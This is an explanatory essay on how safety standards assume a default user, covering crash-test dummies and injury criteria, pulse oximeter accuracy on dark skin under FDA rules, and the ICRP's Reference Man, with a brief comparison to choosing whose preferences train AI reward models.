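# Default users in safety engineering, from crash-test dummies to pulse oximeters, and what they suggest for AI alignment

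## What a default user is, and how cars and oximeters are tested

Safety standards, written by regulators or industry bodies, set out what a product must do and how its maker must show that it does. US regulators allow a frontal crash to push in an occupant's chest by at most 63 millimetres. Makers of pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, commonly work to an error limit of about three percentage points. Neither limit specifies whose body it applies to, but testing a product requires a particular one. *Standard No. 208; Occupant crash protection*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, applies the 63-millimetre limit to a dummy that represents a midsize man. The dummy is 5 feet 9 inches tall (175 cm) and weighs 171 pounds (78 kg), according to *Crash test dummies*, a guide from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US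 regulator of car safety. Oximeter makers test their devices on the fingers of healthy volunteers in a laboratory.

A specification is the written requirement together with the test that shows a product meets it. Every specification leaves gaps. Gap-filling means settling what was left open, either by making a decision or by repeating what the laboratory did last time. The default user is the person designers or testers assume will use the product when the specification does not say. The assumption can be sensible, because engineers have to test on some body and a mid-sized man is reasonably close to a great many people. The risk is treating a result obtained on him as if it applied to everyone.

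Gaps also open where a specification contradicts itself. The small female dummy in US crash tests wears a zippered, foam-filled vinyl jacket that represents flesh, including breasts. The two sheets of the official drawing showed the breasts in different positions. According to NHTSA's *Anthropomorphic Test Devices HIII 5th Percentile Female Test Dummy Incorporation by Reference* (2025), no jacket made after the dummy entered the regulations in 2000 met the specification. Two manufacturers made different jackets, and from about 2006 the agency tested each car with whichever brand the carmaker had used. The difference matters because the contour of the chest affects where the seat belt lies.

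### Where the default gets in

Svensson (2026), in *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests*, writes that crash tests for both regulation and consumer ratings usually use a model of the average man to represent the average adult. Svensson also tested car seats with an average-sized female dummy, so one exists for rear impacts, but the family of dummies that US laboratories use in frontal tests does not include one. Oximeters are tested on people instead of dummies, so their default user is whoever volunteers.

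The way testers combine results can also introduce a default user. Oximeter makers use a pooled criterion, computing one score over all subjects, so accurate readings on one group can hide errors on another. Crash regulators require the dummy in each front seat to meet every limit, so a good result for the passenger cannot make up for a bad one for the driver. But crash researchers pool data at an earlier stage, when they fit one injury curve to tests on cadavers of different ages and both sexes.

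A test also makes assumptions about behaviour and circumstances. An airbag has to fill in an instant and pushes hardest as it begins to open, so a person's distance from it at that moment matters most. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000) advises drivers to keep at least ten inches between the breastbone and the airbag cover. A short driver may sit closer than that to reach the pedals, and an unbelted passenger slides forward when the driver brakes. A test with the dummy in the prescribed position covers neither case, so each needs a separate test.

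*Pulse Oximeters*, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lists poor circulation, skin pigmentation, skin thickness, skin temperature, tobacco use and nail polish as factors that can affect an oximeter reading. Some of these are lasting traits and others change from day to day, but a laboratory can unintentionally hold them all constant through its choice of volunteers and a warm room. Hospital use is different, and *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) used readings from intensive-care patients on mechanical ventilators.

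### How a frontal crash test works

NHTSA explains that a frontal crash involves two collisions. The car hits something, and then the occupant, still moving at up to the car's earlier speed, hits the inside of the car. Belts and airbags are meant to soften the second collision, and the crash test measures how well they do.

In the US compliance test, a car runs into a fixed rigid barrier with a dummy in each outer front seat. With belts fastened, the car must pass at any speed up to 48 or 56 km/h, depending on which provisions its maker certifies it under. With belts off, it must pass at any speed from 32 to 40 km/h, and the barrier may be angled up to 30 degrees from perpendicular to the car's path. The injury limits apply to data from the first 300 milliseconds after impact.

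The dummy is made of metal, vinyl and rubber, with sensors inside that record accelerations, forces and deflections, such as how far the breastbone moves toward the spine. The small female version has a steel box for a spine and six bands of spring steel for ribs, each with a damping layer so that it gives somewhat as a human rib does. Jermakian (2022), in *Improving safety for women requires more than a female crash test dummy*, calls the device "a crude representation of the complexity of the human body". Jermakian runs vehicle research at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded body that publishes its own crash ratings.

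Dummies have names such as "50th-percentile male", which means that about half of men are taller than the dummy and half are shorter. The 5th-percentile female is smaller than about 95% of women. NHTSA lists this dummy as 4 feet 11 inches (150 cm) tall and 108 pounds (49 kg). Both belong to the Hybrid III family, the standard dummies for frontal crash tests, which also includes a large man and children aged three, six and ten. Jermakian notes that the small female has a woman's outer dimensions and pelvis but is otherwise largely a scaled-down version of the mid-sized male.

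Percentiles also go out of date. According to Discover's *Why Are There No Crash Test Dummies That Represent Average Women?*, the mid-sized male dummy is still as tall as an average man but weighs nearly 30 pounds less than today's average American man. Because that is about the weight of the average woman, Jermakian argues that, without an average-sized female dummy, the male one is the best available check that belts and airbags can restrain a typical person of either sex. This is a fair defence as far as weight goes, but it doesn't account for differences in shape, posture or bone.

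Turning the sensor traces into a verdict takes some mathematics. For the head, engineers compute the head injury criterion, or HIC:

HIC = maximum over t₁ and t₂ of (t₂ − t₁) × [ (1 / (t₂ − t₁)) × ∫ a(t) dt ]^2.5

Here a(t) is the acceleration of the head in multiples of gravity (g), time is in seconds, and the integral runs from t₁ to t₂. The formula averages the acceleration over each stretch of the crash up to 15 milliseconds long, raises that average to the power 2.5 and multiplies it by the length of the stretch. The score is the highest result. Because of the exponent, doubling the acceleration multiplies the score by about 5.7, while doubling the duration only doubles it. The limit is 700, which a steady acceleration of just under 74 g would reach in 15 milliseconds.

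The other measures are simpler. Chest acceleration must stay at or below 60 g, except for a total of no more than 3 milliseconds, and the breastbone may move no more than 63 mm toward the spine. The neck score, Nij, is the sum of the force along the neck and the bending at its top, each as a fraction of a critical value. It may not exceed 1. For the mid-sized male, the critical values are 6,806 newtons in tension and 310 newton-metres in forward bending, so half of each at the same instant reaches the limit. Neck tension, neck compression and the force through each thigh also have their own limits. The car fails if the dummy exceeds any of these limits.

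Where do such limits come from? Eppinger, Sun and colleagues (1999), in *Development of Improved Injury Criteria*, set out the method behind NHTSA's proposals. Researchers put instruments on cadavers, expose them to crash conditions, and examine them afterwards for injuries. They grade the injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), on which 2 is moderate and 3 serious, and label each test "injury" if anything reached 3 or more and "no injury" otherwise. A moderate injury therefore counts as none. They then fit a logistic regression, a curve of the form

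p = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βx))

where x is a sensor measurement, p is the probability of injury, and α and β are the numbers that make the curve fit the tests best. Somebody still has to decide what probability is acceptable, and Eppinger and colleagues are open about the judgement this takes. The 63 mm chest limit is a case in point. Carmakers had recommended 64 mm for the mid-sized man, the compression at which they put the risk of a severe chest injury (AIS 4 or above) at 5%, and the agency proposed 63.

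The underlying evidence is indirect and represents people unevenly. Living volunteers can be tested only below the level that causes injury, and most have been military personnel, who may not resemble the average adult, as the same report concedes. Cadavers have no muscle tension, and they vary in age, sex and mass. The HIC's originators measured what it takes to fracture a skull and used that as a guide to brain injury, because doctors so often saw concussion and fracture together.

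Engineers mostly set injury limits for other body sizes by scaling existing limits. If two adults are exact scale models of each other, made of the same material, then tolerable compression is proportional to the ratio of their lengths, tolerable force to the square of that ratio, and tolerable acceleration to its inverse. The 1999 proposals for the small female used this method.

| Measure | Mid-sized male, Code of Federal Regulations | Small female, proposal by Eppinger and colleagues |
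|---|---|---|
| HIC over 15 milliseconds | 700 | 700 |
| Chest acceleration | 60 g | 60 g |
| Chest compression | 63 mm | 52 mm |
| Force through each thigh | 2,250 lb (about 10 kN) | 6.8 kN |

Scaling multiplies the chest compression limit by about 0.825 and the thigh force limit by 0.68, which is 0.825 squared. Geometry alone would raise the chest acceleration limit to roughly 73 g, since it implies that a smaller body tolerates more acceleration. Eppinger and colleagues kept it at 60 g because they believed that women's lower bone mineral density would cancel the advantage. They filled this gap deliberately and recorded their reason. Their choice also shows the weakness of scaling, which they acknowledge in the report. Scaled numbers are less reliable the less one body is a scale model of the other.

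### How a pulse oximeter works

Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, absorbs light differently depending on whether it is holding oxygen. Doctors want to know SaO2, the share of haemoglobin in arterial blood that carries oxygen. A laboratory can measure it directly by running a blood sample through a co-oximeter. SpO2 is a pulse oximeter's estimate of SaO2, made without a blood sample.

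The device sends two kinds of light through the fingertip, red at a wavelength of 660 nanometres and infrared at 940. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs more of the red, and haemoglobin with oxygen absorbs more of the infrared. The detector on the far side cannot tell one wavelength from the other, so the two lamps take turns. Skin, bone and the blood in the veins absorb light as well, but at a nearly steady rate, whereas each heartbeat pushes a little extra arterial blood into the finger and makes the absorption rise and fall. The device separates this pulsing part from the steady part and forms a ratio:

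R = (pulsing ÷ steady, at 660 nm) / (pulsing ÷ steady, at 940 nm)

A high R means that the arterial blood absorbs relatively more red light and so holds less oxygen. Dividing by the steady part should, in principle, cancel the effects of the lamps' brightness and the finger's colour and thickness.

In practice the cancelling is incomplete. The theoretical equation for oxygen saturation is (k₁ − k₂R) / (k₃ − k₄R), and its constants depend partly on how far each colour of light travels through the tissue. Tissue scatters red and infrared differently, so their path lengths differ. The ratio of those lengths varies from person to person, so no single set of constants is right for everybody.

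Manufacturers get round this by calibrating on people. They lower the oxygen in the air that healthy volunteers breathe until each volunteer's saturation settles at a plateau, then draw arterial blood, measure its SaO2 with a co-oximeter, and record the device's R at the same moment. They repeat this at saturations from about 100% down to about 75%, according to Open Critical Care's *Oxygen FAQ*, and fit a curve to the pairs, sometimes a second-order polynomial. The device stores this curve and uses it to convert each patient's R into a saturation. The number on the display is in effect the average saturation of the volunteers at that R, so the default user is the average volunteer.

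Checking a finished oximeter also requires volunteers, because no reference material can stand in for a finger at low saturation, according to *Protocol for Controlled Desaturation Tests for Non-Invasive Pulse Oximeter Performance Testing* (Parviainen, Harju and colleagues, 2024). The electronic testers on sale can show that an oximeter is functioning but not that it is accurate. The protocol in the UCSF Hypoxia Lab's *In Vivo Pulse Oximeter Validation Study* (2023) again uses healthy volunteers, brief and stable reductions in oxygen, and arterial samples. Manufacturers can submit the lab's data to the FDA.

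Testers then summarise the errors as the accuracy root mean square, or ARMS:

ARMS = √[ (1/n) × Σ (SpO2 − SaO2)² ]

where n is the number of paired readings. An ARMS of 3 can come from an oximeter that always reads three points too high, or from one that is right on average and scatters by about three points either way. For a patient these are very different instruments. A reading that errs upward is the dangerous kind, because it can produce occult hypoxaemia, meaning blood oxygen that is dangerously low while the display looks acceptable. Martin and colleagues define it as an SaO2 below 88% with an SpO2 above 92%; other researchers draw the lines slightly differently.

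### The same question about AI systems

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. That target may be a written specification of good behaviour or people's stated preferences. A common way to align language models, the programs behind chat assistants, is to have people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices, then use its scores to train the assistant. A target such as "be helpful and avoid harm" is like "limit chest compression" in that neither mentions a particular person. Someone still chooses who compares the answers, how to combine their disagreements, and what kind of user and conversation to assume. Researchers dispute whether the rest of the work is neutral engineering once the target is fixed. Cars and oximeters have been in use for decades, so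 they offer a way to examine that question.

The evidence is of several kinds, which do not always agree. The text of a standard shows whom its drafters had in mind, but not whether anyone was harmed. Calculation can show that a pass mark could hide a group's errors, but not that any actual device has passed this way. Laboratory studies can vary the body while holding everything else constant, but they use dummies, cadavers or healthy volunteers. Injury and hospital records cover real crashes and patients, but in them differences between bodies are mixed with differences in cars, illnesses and treatment. Sometimes a regulator or manufacturer changes the assumed user, and researchers can study what happens next.

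## What the standards said, and how the default person got into them

US regulators wrote the first crash test dummy into the Code of Federal Regulations in the 1970s. According to NHTSA's *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026), a report to Congress, the early work centred on a midsize man, whom engineers scaled down to a very small woman and up to a very large man to cover the extremes. The small female Hybrid III dummy dates from more than 35 years ago, according to NHTSA's *THOR 5TH Overview*, a handout about its intended successor. It entered the regulations in 2000, so it seems to have existed for about a decade before any US rule used it.

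### Which dummy sits where

Linder and Svensson (2019), in *Road safety*, listed the dummies used in the main regulations with help from the Swedish transport authorities and Euro NCAP, the European consumer-rating programme. They then checked the regulations with carmakers and test laboratories. EU governments approve new cars against the five UN regulations in the table. The two federal standards apply only in the US.

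| Rule | Test | Adult occupant, as of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 16 | seat belts | 75.5 kg manikin with a man's torso |
| UN Regulation 94 | frontal crash | mid-sized male |
| UN Regulation 137 | frontal crash | mid-sized male and small female |
| UN Regulation 95 | side crash | mid-sized male |
| UN Regulation 135 | side crash into a pole | mid-sized male |
| US Standard 208 | frontal crash | mid-sized male and small female |
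| US Standard 214 | side crash | mid-sized male and small female |
| Euro NCAP | frontal and side ratings | same dummies as the UN regulations |
| Euro NCAP, optional | low-speed rear impact | mid-sized male |

The seat matters as well as the dummy. Under UN Regulation 137, the male dummy drives and the small female dummy rides beside him, as in the frontal test behind the US government's star ratings. In the barrier test of US Standard 214, the male sits in front and the small female behind. Standard 208 treats the two more equally, with frontal tests that put the male in both front seats and others that put the small female in both. Euro NCAP put the small female at the wheel in the full-width frontal test it introduced in 2015. A passenger has no steering wheel in front of her, so a rating that always seats the female dummy there doesn't show how a small woman would fare as the driver.

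US frontal crash tests have included a female dummy since the 2000s, though people often claim that carmakers test only with male ones. NHTSA uses a small female dummy both in moving crashes and in static tests, where technicians fire an airbag at a dummy sitting close to it, and many vehicles cannot be sold until their makers certify that they pass. The headline of NBC News' *Federal government to require car companies to use female crash test dummies*, from November 2025, is misleading because carmakers were already using a female dummy and the announcement required nothing new of them. The article itself is more careful, and quotes NHTSA's administrator explaining that companies could start buying the new dummy before the agency formally adopts it.

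The regulations still lack a dummy the size of an average woman. Linder and Svensson reproduce body measurements from a 1983 American study, in which the small woman was 151 cm tall and weighed 47 kg, the average woman 162 cm and 62 kg, and the average man 175 cm and 77 kg. On Swedish growth curves, the small woman is the size of a girl of 12 or 13. By weight, the average woman was halfway between the small female dummy and the average male one. American women have become heavier since 1983, and if Jermakian is right that the average woman now weighs about as much as the male dummy, her weight is no longer midway between the two.

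Linder and Svensson go further, writing that no dummy in these tests represents the female part of the adult population. This is too strong, because the rules do include a dummy labelled female. The claim is fairer about where that dummy came from. The drafters of UN Regulation 137 say that it represents the smallest segment of the adult population and that its dimensions were scaled from the mid-sized male.

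In a footnote to a proposal for a more advanced midsize male dummy, THOR-50M, NHTSA (2023) explained why it considered two such dummies enough. It calls the approach "bookend" testing, with an average man at one end of the range of occupants and a small woman at the other. The idea is that if a car protects people at both ends, it should protect those in between.

That is a reasonable engineering argument if two conditions hold. Injury risk has to change smoothly with body size, so that people between the two sizes don't fare worse than those at either end, and each dummy has to respond as a person of its size would. The second condition is the weak one, because scaling misses the differences in shape between women and men, and a third size scaled from the same man would miss them too. The two sizes also leave out the half of men who are bigger than the larger dummy. NHTSA adds in its footnote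 that it is supporting research on the possible benefits of other dummies, including one representing an average woman.

### What the oximeter rules asked for

The drafters of the oximeter rules, by contrast, did mention the group that the devices served badly. US makers usually bring a new oximeter to market through the FDA's 510(k) route, by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In *Pulse Oximeters – Premarket Notification Submissions* (2013), the FDA recommended testing on at least ten healthy volunteers, including at least two "darkly pigmented" people or 15% of the pool, whichever was larger.

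The agency gave no skin-tone scale for "darkly pigmented", so laboratories had to decide for themselves who qualified. It also set no separate limit for those volunteers, whose readings were pooled with everyone else's into a single ARMS. The limit was 3% for finger clips and 3.5% for ear clips and for reflectance sensors, which read light that bounces back from the skin. The 2017 edition of the international standard, ISO 80601-2-61, allowed up to 4%.

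Both researchers and the FDA had considered dark skin. Bickler, Feiner and Severinghaus published a laboratory study of pigmentation and oximeter accuracy in 2005, eight years before the guidance. The FDA called for a few dark-skinned people to be included in the tests, but it did not ask makers to show that the device worked for them.

After a safety warning in 2021, two meetings of outside advisers and a discussion paper, the FDA published a proposed replacement, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025).

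| | 2013 guidance | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | at least 10 | 150 or more |
| Paired readings | at least 200 | 3,000 or more |
| Volunteers with dark skin | 2, or 15% if that is more | at least 25% in the darkest of three groups |
| How to assess skin colour | not specified | by eye on a ten-step scale, and with a colour meter |
| ARMS, finger clip | 3% or less | below 3%, with statistical confidence |
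| ARMS, ear clip and reflectance | 3.5% or less | below 3%, with statistical confidence |
| Gap in average error between skin tones | no limit | below 3.5 points at SaO2 of 70–85%, below 1.5 points above 85% |

The ten-step scale is the Monk Skin Tone scale, and testers compare it with the volunteer's forehead. The draft groups steps 1 to 4, 5 to 7, and 8 to 10. Because two testers can disagree by a step, the FDA also recommends the individual typology angle, or ITA, which comes from a colour meter:

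ITA = arctan[(L* − 50) / b*] × 180/π

L* measures lightness from 0 (black) to 100 (white), and b* measures how yellow the skin is. Skin with an L* of 70 and a b* of 15 has an ITA of about 53 degrees, while dark skin with an L* of 30 and a b* of 10 has an ITA of about −63. The draft recommends that at least half of the darkest group have an ITA of −50 or lower. In a trial of 150 people, the darkest group would have about 38 people, at least 19 of whom would meet that threshold. Without it, a laboratory could fill the group with people whose skin is only just dark enough to qualify.

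Testers would compare the average error of the three skin-tone groups, pair by pair, and estimate how much the error changes over 100 points of ITA, measured where the light enters the finger. The limits are not especially tight. At a true saturation of 80%, a device that reads three points higher on the darkest volunteers than on the lightest could still pass, provided the trial was large enough to show that the gap was under 3.5 points. The limit is stricter above 85%, where doctors make many of their decisions about giving oxygen.

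The FDA also recommends that nobody from the calibration study take part in the accuracy test. A maker who had fitted the device's curve to a mostly pale group and followed this advice would then test it on new people, a quarter of them with dark skin, and would be much more likely to find any resulting error.

The volunteers are still healthy adults, and the draft excludes anyone whose skin tone is uneven at the forehead or the sensor. The FDA's advisers said in 2022 that factors other than pigmentation, including poor circulation, explain part of the difference in performance. For devices whose makers claim that they work with poor circulation, the draft suggests a bench test with an electronic tester, which cannot show that a reading is accurate. Makers therefore still don't have to show that a device is accurate on patients in shock with cold hands, whatever the patients' skin colour.

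### A default person described in full

Radiation protection specialists, by contrast, wrote down exactly who their default person was. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) is an independent body whose recommendations underlie most national dose limits. Its experts had to calculate doses to organs, because nobody can put a meter inside the liver of a worker who has breathed in radioactive dust. The absorbed dose to an organ is the energy deposited in it divided by its mass, so the same energy gives twice the dose to an organ half as heavy. The calculation requires a mass for every organ and a figure for how much air, water and food the person takes in.

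The commission's *Report of the Task Group on Reference Man* (1975) describes Reference Man as a Caucasian, 20 to 30 years old, 170 cm tall and 70 kg. He lived in a climate with an average temperature between 10 and 20 °C and had the habits of a Western European or North American. He breathed about 23 cubic metres of air a day and took in about three litres of water, including the water in his food. Climate and habits matter in a radiation standard because someone doing heavy work in the heat drinks and breathes more, and so takes in more of whatever has contaminated the water or the air.

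The report also had figures for a woman, 160 cm tall and 58 kg, but the ICRP used the man to work out its limits on workers' intake of radioactive material. The task group wanted a fixed set of figures so that two laboratories calculating the same exposure would get the same dose, and so that anyone could adjust the result for a person who differed from him. It did not claim that he was an average human being. Stating the figures was much better than leaving the assumed person unspecified, because a reader in India or Japan could see at once what to change. People may not have made the adjustment, though, since a fixed reference is easy to use without one.

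The ICRP replaced him in stages. *Basic Anatomical and Physiological Data for Use in Radiological Protection* (2002) has reference values for both sexes at six ages, from newborn to adult. The adult man is now 176 cm and 73 kg, and the adult woman 163 cm and 60 kg. Then, in its general recommendations of 2007, the commission changed how it computes effective dose, the single number that it compares with a limit:

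E = Σ w(T) × [H(T, male) + H(T, female)] / 2

H(T) is the dose to organ T, weighted for the type of radiation, and w(T) reflects how much harm a dose to that organ is likely to do. The formula now includes the woman, but it averages her organ doses with the man's, even when a given intake produces a larger dose in hers. The weights w(T) are also averages, taken over both sexes and all ages. The commission did this on purpose because it wanted one limit for everybody. Including a group in the calculation and protecting that group are therefore separate decisions, much as with the two dark-skinned volunteers in 2013.

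### Why this person and not another

Historians and engineers have offered several explanations for such defaults, and the documents support them unequally.

The need for results that can be compared over time is the best documented, and the small female dummy's jacket, which never matched its official drawings, is a good example. In 2003 one of the dummy's two manufacturers, First Technology Safety Systems, petitioned NHTSA to change the drawings to match the jacket it was already selling. The agency refused because it said the differences had no significant effect as long as the seat belt was in the right place. Studies by the Canadian transport ministry and the carmakers' trade association then found that the two brands of dummy performed differently in the US tests. An industry committee started work on a common jacket in 2006 and published a design in 2013. The carmakers petitioned for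 it in 2014, and the new rule took effect in February 2025.

During those two decades the main argument for the common jacket was that a dummy wearing it gave essentially the same results as one wearing the old jackets. It makes sense to want this if you have years of test results and do not want a car's score to jump because of a new jacket. But matching old results is a different aim from making the chest more like a woman's, and it favours whatever shape came first. The new contour blends the breasts more gradually into the torso than the old drawing did, and the industry had settled on that shape before the regulator did.

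The same pressure will apply to the next dummy. NHTSA plans to crash the same car models with the old and new small female dummies and compare the results to check that the new injury limits are reasonable. Some check of this kind is unavoidable, but if the agency adjusted the limits until current cars scored about as well as before, the new limits would keep some of the old dummy's assumptions. Oximeter makers face a similar pressure, because the 510(k) route involves comparing a new device with an older one.

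Another explanation is that researchers used the data they had. The use of military volunteers and scaled male data supports this for injury limits. It does not explain the choice of body size, because the 1983 study measured average women as well as average men. Engineers lacked evidence of how women's bodies respond to a crash, which only experiments on women's bodies could supply. NHTSA is now running or analysing tests on female cadavers for the neck, chest, abdomen, pelvis, hip, shin and ankle, and pairing many of them with tests of the new dummy. It is also collecting the data needed for an average-sized female dummy, in case it decides to have one.

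There is less evidence for oximeters. Even in its 2025 draft, the FDA recommends taking volunteers consecutively from an available pool of healthy people, so availability is part of the official method. Laboratories in places where most people have light skin plausibly ended up with mostly light-skinned volunteers, which would be enough to produce the default without anyone intending it. But the rules don't show who actually volunteered, and the minimum of two dark-skinned volunteers is only the fewest a laboratory could include.

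Cost is a common explanation and probably a correct one, although regulators rarely give it as their reason. The best evidence is how much work a new dummy takes. *NHTSA's THOR-05F Development Update* (Hutter, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2026) gives the schedule for THOR-05F, the new small female dummy. The agency and the manufacturer Humanetics built three prototypes between 2015 and 2018, NHTSA tested them until 2022, engineers then redesigned the chest, and another round of tests ran into 2025. That is ten years of work on one size. A regulator who expects this will ask whether the two existing sizes are enough, and the bookend argument provides a reason to say yes. This doesn't prove that the argument was an excuse.

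The last explanation comes from sociologists of technology, who suggest that when designers lack information about users, they assume users are like themselves. For *Configuring the User*, Woolgar (1991) watched usability trials at a company developing a new range of microcomputers. He argued that the staff were defining who the user was and what that person could reasonably do, as well as learning about users. *The De-Scription of Technical Objects* (Akrich, 1992) makes a related argument about equipment. One of its examples is a solar lighting kit that French engineers designed for use in Africa. They fixed the length of the wires and chose non-standard connectors so that users could not interfere with the system. As a result, users could not put the lamp where the room needed it or buy replacement parts locally. The engineers had never written down a default user, but owners had to use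 the kit as the engineers had assumed they would.

Akrich later used the term "I-methodology" for designers' habit of consulting their own experience as if they were ordinary users. In *Configuring the User as Everybody*, Oudshoorn, Rommes and Stienstra (2004) found this habit among the designers of two electronic communication networks, one public and one commercial. Both teams said they were building for everyone. The designers, most of them men, relied heavily on their own interests and skills, and the networks suited people like themselves. The teams' sincerity seems to have made the problem harder to notice, because designing for "everyone" left them with no particular person to check the design against.

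This account fits software well but is doubtful for crash dummies. The mid-sized male dummy was based on body-measurement statistics, not on the engineers themselves, and regulators knew it did not represent everyone because they had it scaled to other sizes. Reference Man fits the account better, since his climate and customs were those of many of the people who worked on him. They were also those of the countries with the most published data on organs and diets. No document shows which mattered more, and either would probably have led to the same report.

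### Where the rules stand in 2026

THOR-05F has a published design but no legal force yet. The US transportation secretary presented it on 20 November 2025, and the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils Design* (2025) says that the government will consider it for safety ratings and compliance tests once it has published a final rule. NHTSA has since released the drawings, assembly manual and qualification procedures, but it was still working on the seating procedures and the injury criteria. The injury criteria matter more, because without them a laboratory can record what happens to the dummy but cannot pass or fail the car. NBC News reported that the dummy was not expected in new-car tests until 2027 or 2028. No final rule had appeared by June 2026, when Humanetics' *A Crash Test Dummy Built for Women Wins Top Global Innovation Award*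 (2026) still described regulators in the US, the EU and China as moving toward adoption. Humanetics makes the dummy, so if anything it has a reason to make adoption sound close.

The dummy being female may not fully explain the delay, because the new male dummy has been delayed too. NHTSA proposed adding THOR-50M to the regulations in September 2023 and was still considering the comments in 2026. A congressional committee did describe the changes to the ratings that concern the female dummy as "long overdue". A dummy representing an average-sized woman is further off than either, since the agency has yet to decide whether it needs one.

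The FDA's new oximeter guidance is also unfinished. Every page of the January 2025 version is marked "Draft – Not for Implementation". The 2013 guidance stays in place until a final version replaces it, so a manufacturer can still follow it and test an oximeter on ten people, two of whom have dark skin. Even the final version will only contain recommendations, and a company can depart from them if it meets the law in another way. Some manufacturers have not waited for the final version. Medtronic (2026), announcing clearance of a new system in June, noted that its studies had covered the full range of skin tones and that a new edition of the ISO standard had just come out. Philips (2026) wrote in July that its testing was in line with "evolving FDA recommendations", which suggests that the agency had still not settled them.

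## How a product can meet its standard and fail a group

A device can pass a pooled ARMS limit while reading dangerously high on part of the test group, and some arithmetic shows how.

### What one error score hides

ARMS combines two kinds of error. Write each error, SpO2 minus SaO2, as b + d, where b is the bias (the average error) and d is the random part, which averages zero. Squaring gives b² + 2bd + d². Over many readings the middle term averages zero and d² averages the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation (SD). So

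ARMS² = bias² + SD²

The table is an illustration with invented inputs. Random error has a standard deviation of 2 points for everyone. On average, the device reads correctly for people with lighter skin and 2 points too high for people with darker skin.

| | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of volunteers | 85% | 15% | 100% |
| Bias | 0 | +2 | +0.3 |
| ARMS | 2.0 | 2.83 | 2.14 |
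| Chance of reading above 92% when SaO2 is 90% | 16% | 50% | 21% |

Every ARMS in the table is under 3. The pooled figure is the square root of the weighted average of the squares, √(0.85 × 4 + 0.15 × 8). But suppose doctors act on readings of 92% or lower, and a patient's true saturation is 90%. A lighter-skinned patient's readings follow a bell curve centred on 90 with an SD of 2, so 16% of them are above 92 and look acceptable. A darker-skinned patient's readings centre on 92, so half of them look acceptable.

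Squaring also discards the direction of the error. If the device read 2 points too low on darker skin, ARMS would still be 2.83, but the chance of missing a saturation of 90% would be about 2%.

A device could have a much larger bias than this one and still pass on the pooled score. With two dark-skinned volunteers out of ten and the same random error, it could read 4.9 points too high on both and score 2.97. When their true saturation was 90%, it would show more than 92% about 93% of the time.

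Small shifts matter this much because doctors compare readings with a cut-off. Tekwe, Oladuti and colleagues (2026), in *Inferential Validity of Digital Health Measures*, found the same effect in glucose monitors. Spending more than 4% of the time below 70 mg/dL counts as a clinically important burden of low glucose. When 45 people wore two brands at the same time, 17 exceeded that limit on one brand and none did on the other. The paper also analysed a set of oximeter readings that agreed acceptably with arterial blood on average. The oximeters showed 90% or more despite an SaO2 below 90% in 6.6% of observations on light skin, 6.2% on medium skin and 18.9% on dark skin.

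Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, ran a calculation like the one above with published hospital figures. The average bias was 1.16 points for Black patients and 0.44 for white patients, with SDs of 4.48 and 3.80. They calculated that, when the oximeter reads 94%, 14% of Black patients and 7% of white patients have an SaO2 below 88%. Over all readings of 92% or more, the risk was 5.4% for Black patients and 2.6% for white patients, a ratio of 2.1. A 0.72-point difference in bias, with somewhat more scatter, was enough to double the risk.

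The review that supplied these figures found a ratio of 1.84 by counting cases. The agreement is encouraging, but the two numbers are not fully independent because both come from that review. The calculation also assumes that errors follow a bell curve, which matters most for rare, large errors. The calculated ratio of 6.6 at a displayed 100%, where the risk is below 1% for both groups, therefore deserves little weight.

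In intensive care, Martin and colleagues found that ARMS does not reflect these differences well in practice either. *The accuracy of pulse oximetry in measuring oxygen saturation*, a systematic review, concluded that oximeters meet international accuracy thresholds overall but may read too high on dark skin in hospitals, and that this could matter for patients near a cut-off.

### Why two volunteers are too few

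Reporting the dark-skinned volunteers' results separately would be an improvement, but two people are too few to estimate the group's average bias reliably. Bias differs between people with equally dark skin because their fingers differ in other ways. Suppose these personal biases have an SD of 1.5 points (an invented figure). A 95% confidence interval for the group's average bias is then the measured average plus or minus t × 1.5/√n, where n is the number of people and t is a multiplier that is larger when n is small, because the tester must estimate the spread from the same people.

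| Volunteers | t | Interval around the measured bias |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.7 | ± 13.5 points |
| 6 | 2.57 | ± 1.6 points |
| 30 | 2.05 | ± 0.6 points |
| 38 | 2.03 | ± 0.5 points |

Even if earlier tests had established the spread of 1.5 points, the interval for two people would shrink only to about ±2.1, which is still too wide to distinguish a harmless device from the one in the first example. If the true average bias were +2, about one such study in six would measure less than +1.

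Taking more readings from the same people doesn't solve this. Averaging twenty readings from one finger reduces the device's random error, but every reading includes the bias specific to that finger. Two hundred paired readings from ten people therefore contain much less information about skin tone than two hundred from two hundred people would.

*The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia* describes a study that followed the FDA and ISO recommendations for sample size and, as a result, could not fully assess the effect of skin pigment. *A multicentre prospective observational study comparing arterial blood gas values* describes a study in Australia and New Zealand whose researchers calculated in advance that two groups of 21 patients would give an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference in bias. Detecting a 1-point difference with the same probability would take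 about four times as many patients, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference.

Sources disagree about what the current ISO standard requires. *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* reports that the 2017 edition requires two darkly pigmented people out of ten, whereas Martin and colleagues write that it has no skin tone requirement. According to the laser study, a 2025 draft raises the minimum to 24 people, six of them from the three darkest steps of the Monk scale. That is a large improvement, but with a margin of ±1.6 points, a test on six people would often miss a bias worth worrying about.

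The 38 or so people in the darkest group of the FDA's draft would do much better. A maker has to show with 95% confidence that the gap between groups is under 1.5 points, so the measured gap has to be smaller than that. With 38 people in each of two groups and the same invented spread, it would have to be below about 0.8 points. A small trial therefore makes the draft's test harder to pass, whereas under the old guidance it made a bias harder to see.

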